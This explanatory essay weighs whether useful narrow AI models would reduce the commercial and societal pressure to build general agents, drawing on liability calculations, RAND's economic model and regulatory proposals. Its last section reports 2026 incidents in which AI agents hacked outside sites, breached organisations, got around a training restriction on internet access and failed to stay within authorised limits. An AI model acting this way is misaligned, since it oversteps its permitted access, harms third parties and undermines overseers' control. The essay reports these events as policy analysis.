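Staff impressions are less reliable. In informal polls at Anthropic in October, some employees guessed that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, written about an earlier Anthropic report, had warned that people answer such surveys poorly.

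### Whether the gains feed on themselves

A modest speed-up would matter much more if it kept growing. Suppose each new generation of models makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last one did, but also takes twice as much research to develop. If the first generation takes 12 months, the second takes 16 and the third about 21, so progress slows unless the laboratory adds people or chips. If each generation took only 1.2 times as much research, the second would take 9.6 months and the third 7.7, and development would keep getting faster without more people or chips.

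Cunningham and co-authors judged in September 2026 that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to do this. METR's estimate is consistent with that judgment, because research can go 1.7 times as fast without the next speed-up arriving any sooner.

The laboratories have to decide what to build before anyone knows how strong the loop will become. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used to expect that AI could build itself by the end of 2028 and now considers 2027 more likely, according to Vlădescu. A laboratory that believes this has a strong reason to invest in research agents early. Rivals in an ordinary market can copy a better model within months, but with a self-sustaining loop the leader might pull further ahead every month, so even a small initial lead could be very valuable.

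### Which motives narrow models could affect

Faster research earns money only when customers pay for the resulting models or investors expect them to. If narrow models took half the future market, each month's lead in the earlier example might be worth $500 million instead of $1 billion, and the agent's value would fall from $12 billion to $6 billion. Customers who are satisfied with narrow models therefore reduce the laboratory's demand for the agent, but only by lowering the sales it expects later. Narrow models could also leave the laboratory with less money for chips, however much it wants to automate its research.

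Even a company that sold only specialised services would want a good research agent, because the agent could build those services more cheaply. Research is therefore the part of the commercial demand for general agents that narrow products would find hardest to replace. The specialised research tools that Drexler had in mind are the best candidates to replace it, but neither laboratory seems to rely on them.

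The laboratories also give motives other than profit. OpenAI says it is automating research partly because this could help solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and partly to make advanced AI cheaper for everyone. Cheaper AI would also bring OpenAI more customers, so its spending can't show whether it cares more about public benefit or profit.

The safety motive is a little easier to check. In a sample week in July, Anthropic used about 6% of its research computing for safety work, or about 12% of the computing for research driven by AI. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic considers these estimates conservative and that some safety research needs people more than computing. Still, the shares are so small that safety research can explain only a fraction of the investment in research agents.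 A specialised tool for finding faults in models could meet some of the need for safety research, but it would not satisfy researchers who want to build general AI because they find it fascinating or think it is their mission.

Fear of rivals seems to keep some people working faster than they would like. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI published its September report the same weekend that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and mandatory safety rules. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement, which Clark reprinted in his newsletter, describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

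For companies, much of that pressure comes from the need for profit, since a laboratory that falls behind loses customers and investors. Governments also worry about military power. Narrow systems could meet many military needs, such as guiding a drone or finding weaknesses in an enemy's software. But a government that expects another country to automate research first will worry about every weapon and technology that the research might produce. The money its own companies make from fraud detection and advertising is unlikely to ease that worry.

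## Whether useful narrow models make restraint cheaper

A government that fears a rival's military may refuse to restrict general agents whatever the alternatives. Other governments might hesitate mainly because their citizens would miss out on medicines, income and convenience, and narrow models could supply some of those. This is a weaker hope than the one in the services debate, because companies might want to build general agents as much as ever. But a society with good narrow models would give up less by stopping those companies.

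Like commercial pressure, what a society gives up is a difference:

cost of restraint = gains with general agents − gains with the best AI that society still allows

For the illustrative company with 10,000 tasks, narrow models at $20,000 each would cut the cost of a ban on free general agents by more than half. For a whole society, the calculation also has to include what customers gain and the harm agents do to people, neither of which appears in a developer's accounts.

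### What the proposals would allow

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In a detailed 2025 proposal, he argued that the greatest danger comes from systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins at least as well as an expert but can't do anything else. Aguirre counts GPT-4 as general, but neither autonomous nor as good as an expert.

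Aguirre's proposed rules get stricter as a system combines more of these properties. The developer of a system with one of them might have to make a case for its safety before releasing it. With two, the developer would also have to register the system and submit to independent audits. With all three, the developer would need a government's approval before training began. Nobody could train a model with more than 10^27 operations or run one at more than 10^20 operations a second. No model had reached that training limit when Aguirre wrote.

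Aguirre expects society to lose surprisingly little under these rules, because AI can speed up science without replacing scientists. He admits that cures for many diseases would come later, and he considers this a real loss. AlphaFold shows how much a narrow model can achieve, and it needed only about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. But it is a favourable example, because predicting a protein's shape has a clear input and output. Many of the tasks that narrow models don't handle are harder to define.

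Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and the president of the same institute, would instead allow all tool AI that meets national safety standards and treat AGI like a drug that regulators have not yet approved. *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) defines tool AI as "AI that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". To win approval for AGI, developers would have to quantify its risk, as makers of jet engines do. Tegmark argued that waiting would sacrifice little, because AGI "does not add much value at the present time" beyond what tools will deliver.

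Tegmark made a similar case on stage in Lisbon that November, according to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024). A year later, he sorted systems by Aguirre's three properties, according to Web Summit's *The 95% AI* (2025), an AI-generated summary of his talk that may be inaccurate.

Tegmark's 2024 definition of a tool includes any system that people can control, whatever its scope. Self-driving cars qualify, and so would a general agent that somebody had learned to control. His claim that tools can do almost everything people want is therefore partly true by definition, and it doesn't show that narrow models could do the same. The commercial incentive to build AGI also remains in his account, because he expects companies that learn to control AGI to make great profits from it. He wants that prospect to motivate their research on control.

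In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI. One part would suggest theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both parts would account for uncertainty. Developers would train the system to explain and predict, without giving it goals of its own. Scientists could use it to plan experiments, and companies could use it to estimate whether an ordinary AI agent's planned action would cause harm.

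A Scientist AI would be general without being an agent. It could therefore help with many of the small, irregular tasks that would never earn back the cost of building a narrow model. A society that had one would give up only the extra value agents provide by acting on answers themselves. That could still be a lot, because of the human delay Gwern describes. Someone could remove the delay by repeatedly asking the system which action would best achieve a goal and having ordinary software carry out each answer, so a law that allowed a Scientist AI would also need to cover what people connect to it.

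### How liability would change a developer's choice

Aguirre's quickest measure would make developers and hosts of systems with all three properties strictly liable for harm, so they would have to pay even if nobody could show that they were careless. An injured person could recover the full amount from any one of the companies responsible. Executives and directors could be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A developer could avoid the stricter rules by showing that its system was small, weak, narrow, passive or reliably safe.

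Suppose a developer expects to earn $500 million a year from a general agent or $300 million a year from a set of specialised services. The commercial pressure to build the agent is the difference, $200 million a year. The agent also has a 1% chance each year of causing $30 billion of damage to other people, so the expected damage is $300 million a year. The services carry no such risk. The table gives amounts in millions of dollars a year.

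| What the developer has to pay | Expected payment | Profit from the agent | Commercial pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 500 | 200 |
| All the damage, but only if a court finds fault, which happens one time in five | 60 | 440 | 140 |
| All the damage, whoever is at fault | 300 | 200 | −100 |
| The same, but the developer goes bankrupt after paying $5 billion | 50 | 450 | 150 |

Strict liability makes the services the better choice as long as the developer can pay damages. If it can't, most of the effect disappears, so Aguirre has good reason to want other companies and individual executives to share the liability. A cloud provider with $25 billion to lose would examine an agent carefully before agreeing to host it.

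Expected liability payments deter a developer from building a general agent only if they exceed the commercial pressure to build it. If the specialised services would earn only $100 million, that pressure would start at $400 million, and $300 million of expected payments would not stop the developer. Better narrow models reduce the pressure, so a weaker liability law can work.

The calculation uses the developer's own estimate of the risk. A developer that thinks the chance of disaster is 0.1% will expect to pay $30 million in damages, so it will build the agent. Nobody can collect damages after a disaster that destroys the courts. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong way to prevent the largest risks and wants regulation to take over once governments have had time to write it.

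American courts would probably not apply strict liability to an agent's design without a change in the law. The Hyperdimensional newsletter's *How Should AI Liability Work* explains that influential guidance for judges has treated design defects more like negligence since 1998. Under that guidance, judges weigh a product's risks against its usefulness and generally ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. A good narrow model might help an injured person's case by showing that a safer product could have done the job, though a court could decide that it was a different product. Aguirre would avoid the question by having legislators classify the most dangerous AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, as the law already does with explosives.

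The exemptions would be hard to apply to the specialised products now on sale. Harvey's legal model, Tenet, is an agent built on a general-purpose model, although it looks narrow because it serves one profession. Aguirre's exemption for passive systems covers only those that would remain passive after modest changes, and many general-purpose models would not qualify because a developer can turn them into agents by adding the right software. If regulators applied the exemptions strictly, Harvey would lose the advantage over general agents that liability is supposed to give it, but leniency would let developers sell a general agent as a collection of professional ones.

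### Two economies in 2045

The most explicit estimate of what a whole economy would give up comes from the policy research organisation RAND. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, compared two imaginary economies between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI only ever assists people. In Agent World, it can also replace them:

output in Tool World = K^α × (A × H)^(1 − α)

output in Agent World = K^α × (A × (H + ωN))^(1 − α)

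K is the stock of buildings and machines, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI agents. Each agent does the work of ω people, where ω is between 1 and 10. The exponent α is 0.35. If an economy with 100 workers added 100 agents, each as productive as a person, its output would rise by 57%, even before it bought any new machines.

The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the economy has and how many agents each unit can run. Hardware gets 15% cheaper every year until it costs 1% of its 2025 price. Starting sometime between 2026 and 2030, agents can also help create more agents, so their number grows faster as hardware gets cheaper.

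Technology improves through research, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. The effective number of researchers is:

Tool World: human researchers × (1 + boost from tools)

Agent World: human researchers + (AI researchers × their productivity relative to a person)

The boost from tools is between 10% and 90%, while an AI researcher is worth between 1 and 20 people. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different combinations of the uncertain values:

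| | Average yearly growth | Median yearly growth | Average output in 2045, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World's economy therefore grew faster than Tool World's, by 3.8 percentage points a year on average and 2.6 at the median. The report gives inconsistent figures for how much larger Agent World ends up. Its results table puts Agent World at 3.55 times the size of Tool World in 2045, while its text says three times, 3.6 times and nearly four times in different places.

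All of these figures overstate the typical gap. Over 20 years, the median growth rates would make Agent World's output only about 1.65 times as large as Tool World's. A few runs with explosive growth pulled up the average, and in some of them Agent World ended up several orders of magnitude larger. On this evidence, a country that gave up agents would most likely forgo about two-fifths of the output it could have had in 2045, with a small chance of forgoing nearly all of it.

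### Why the gap is so large

The biggest problem with using these results to judge restraint is that tools in Tool World make researchers more productive but no other workers. An accountant with excellent software produces no more than one without it, and a fraud detector adds nothing. This is why 20 years of progress in tools leaves the economy only 3% larger than it would be with no AI. We can learn something from Sytsma's model about what agents might add, but not how much useful narrow models would reduce the cost of doing without agents.

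Agent World's advantage also follows from how Sytsma set up the comparison, as he acknowledges. Tool World can't grow much faster than its human workforce and its supply of new ideas, whereas Agent World can manufacture workers that are each at least as good as a person. He assumes that developers have made these agents safe and that the economy adapts without unemployment or political opposition. He accounts for energy shortages only indirectly, by allowing wide ranges for other quantities.

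The size of the gap depends most on how many agents a unit of hardware can run, a number Sytsma classes as highly speculative, with no direct evidence behind it. The highest value tried was 1,000 times the lowest. The gap also depends heavily on the scale of adoption. Agents brought only marginal gains where they made up less than a quarter of the research workforce, but economies where they made up at least 90% were growing more than 25 percentage points faster than Tool World by 2045. If agents never become that dominant in research, the economic loss from a ban would be much smaller than the average gap.

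Tool World grew faster in about 2% of runs, those where agents were few and inefficient, and only by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Even this small advantage may be exaggerated, because in the equations human researchers get a boost from tools only in Tool World. In a real country with agents, researchers would still use tools, so these runs are weak evidence for restraint.

Sytsma also estimated how much extra value Tool World would need from other sources, such as safety, to be as attractive as Agent World. With future output discounted at 8% a year, a planner who strongly dislikes risk would need the equivalent of 10% more output, worth 1.2 times the economy's output in 2025. A planner who cares much less about risk would need 23%, or 2.8 times 2025 output. If the growth gap continued after 2045, these amounts would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times 2025 output.

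Sytsma considers the requirement modest compared with the cost of a catastrophe. For the planner who cares least about risk, restraint would break even by removing roughly a one-in-ten chance of losing all output from the start. More productive tools would lower the requirement further. Suppose narrow models helped ordinary workers raise output by an average of 10% over the period, while Agent World gained nothing from them because agents already did that work. That would close the whole gap for the cautious planner and more than two-fifths of it for the other. Narrow models could therefore make restraint much cheaper, even under assumptions that strongly favor agents.

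None of these figures measures the incentive facing a company, because restraint can cost a country little and a company a lot, or the reverse. If a developer's new agent took $5 billion of yearly profit from a rival's nearly identical one, the developer would gain $5 billion while national output barely changed. If competition pushed the price of agents down to what they cost to run, national output might rise sharply while developers earned almost nothing.

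### Would tools be enough?

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who defends tool-like AI, wrote in a 2023 discussion of Gwern's essay that he expected people to build agents and find them useful. He did not claim that tools alone would give society the same economic benefits. He argued that most of an agent's intelligence comes from a large model trained only to predict text, which he compared to a forklift. A little further training turns that model into an agent, and he roughly estimated that 99.9% of the computation goes into training the original model.

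This weakens the case for restraint more than Barak's concession does. If the predictive model costs $1 billion to train, the layer that makes it an agent costs about $1 million. The layer's share has probably grown since 2023, because developers now do much more reinforcement learning. A law that allowed general predictive models but banned agents would leave every developer of those models able to build an agent for little extra money. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued in the same discussion that such models are easy to turn into agents and that competition pushes people to do it.

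Nobody can turn AlphaFold into a general agent for 0.1% of its cost. Models like it would lower the economic cost of a ban on general agents. They would also make the ban easier to enforce, because a country could allow these models without also allowing most of what an agent needs. The legal and financial models of 2026 don't have this advantage, since their developers started from Kimi and Qwen, which are general-purpose models.

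The same difference matters for the claim that a slowdown would be nearly painless. Newport argues in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that slowing down OpenAI and Anthropic would affect only research centred on very large language models, and that AI in general would keep advancing. That is right for protein prediction and most fraud detection. But Harvey moved its legal model to a newer general-purpose base within months, and if training stopped everywhere, there would be no newer base to use. A ban on agents alone would let models like Harvey's keep improving, while a cap on training would eventually hold them back too.

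A cap would also need regular tightening. Aguirre cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general models improved at that rate, a model that needs ten times the permitted computation today would fit under the cap in about two and a half years. He acknowledges that a fixed limit would not be useful for very long in that case.

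Some groups might lose nothing from restraint even if the economy as a whole did. Aguirre points to work by the economist Anton Korinek and his collaborators, who found that wages rise at first as machines take over parts of people's jobs, then collapse once machines can do too much of the work. In such an economy, many workers would be better off with tools than with general agents, although total output would be lower. Aguirre is also baffled that venture capitalists oppose limits on AGI, because he thinks AGI would eventually destroy the start-ups they fund. The replacement effect applies to politics too, since a company with profitable specialised products could lobby for a law against building general agents, even though it may not be able to stop a rival itself.

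So far, companies that profit from narrow models seem unlikely to support restraint on general agents, since Google and Meta are building general models themselves. Smaller firms such as Harvey want the models they build on to keep getting better, at least until a general agent can do their customers' work without these firms' products.

A country that limited agents on its own could also grow much more slowly than one that embraced them, as Sytsma noted, although he did not model competition between countries. Aguirre therefore wants the United States and China to agree on limits. Tegmark thinks each would adopt safety standards in its own interest, as countries have for medicines and aircraft, and that they could coordinate afterwards.

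### What slowed general agents in 2026

Developers held back general agents for a time in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. It later halted outside evaluations of hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

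On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

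These reported reasons concern what the agents had done or might do, and they would be just as good if narrow AI had never made money. Executives may have had unpublished commercial reasons, but the public explanations offer little evidence that satisfied customers of narrow models caused the pauses.

OpenAI probably found it easier to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because it had other models to sell. It could keep selling the earlier GPT-6 Astra, and in October it was also selling the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol. Both are general-purpose models. A leading developer's best alternative to releasing a new agent is usually to keep selling the previous one, which works only until a competitor offers something better.

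Much of the debate that followed was therefore about competitors. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on 12 September for companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that they needed to. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He and six technology companies signed an accord on 29 September, but it is voluntary.

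The August pauses lasted only weeks, and both developers kept earning money from the agents they had already released. Tegmark thinks it would be worth waiting a couple of decades for AGI. If developers waited that long, customers would have to rely on tools for far longer than they did in 2026, and the quality of narrow models would matter much more.
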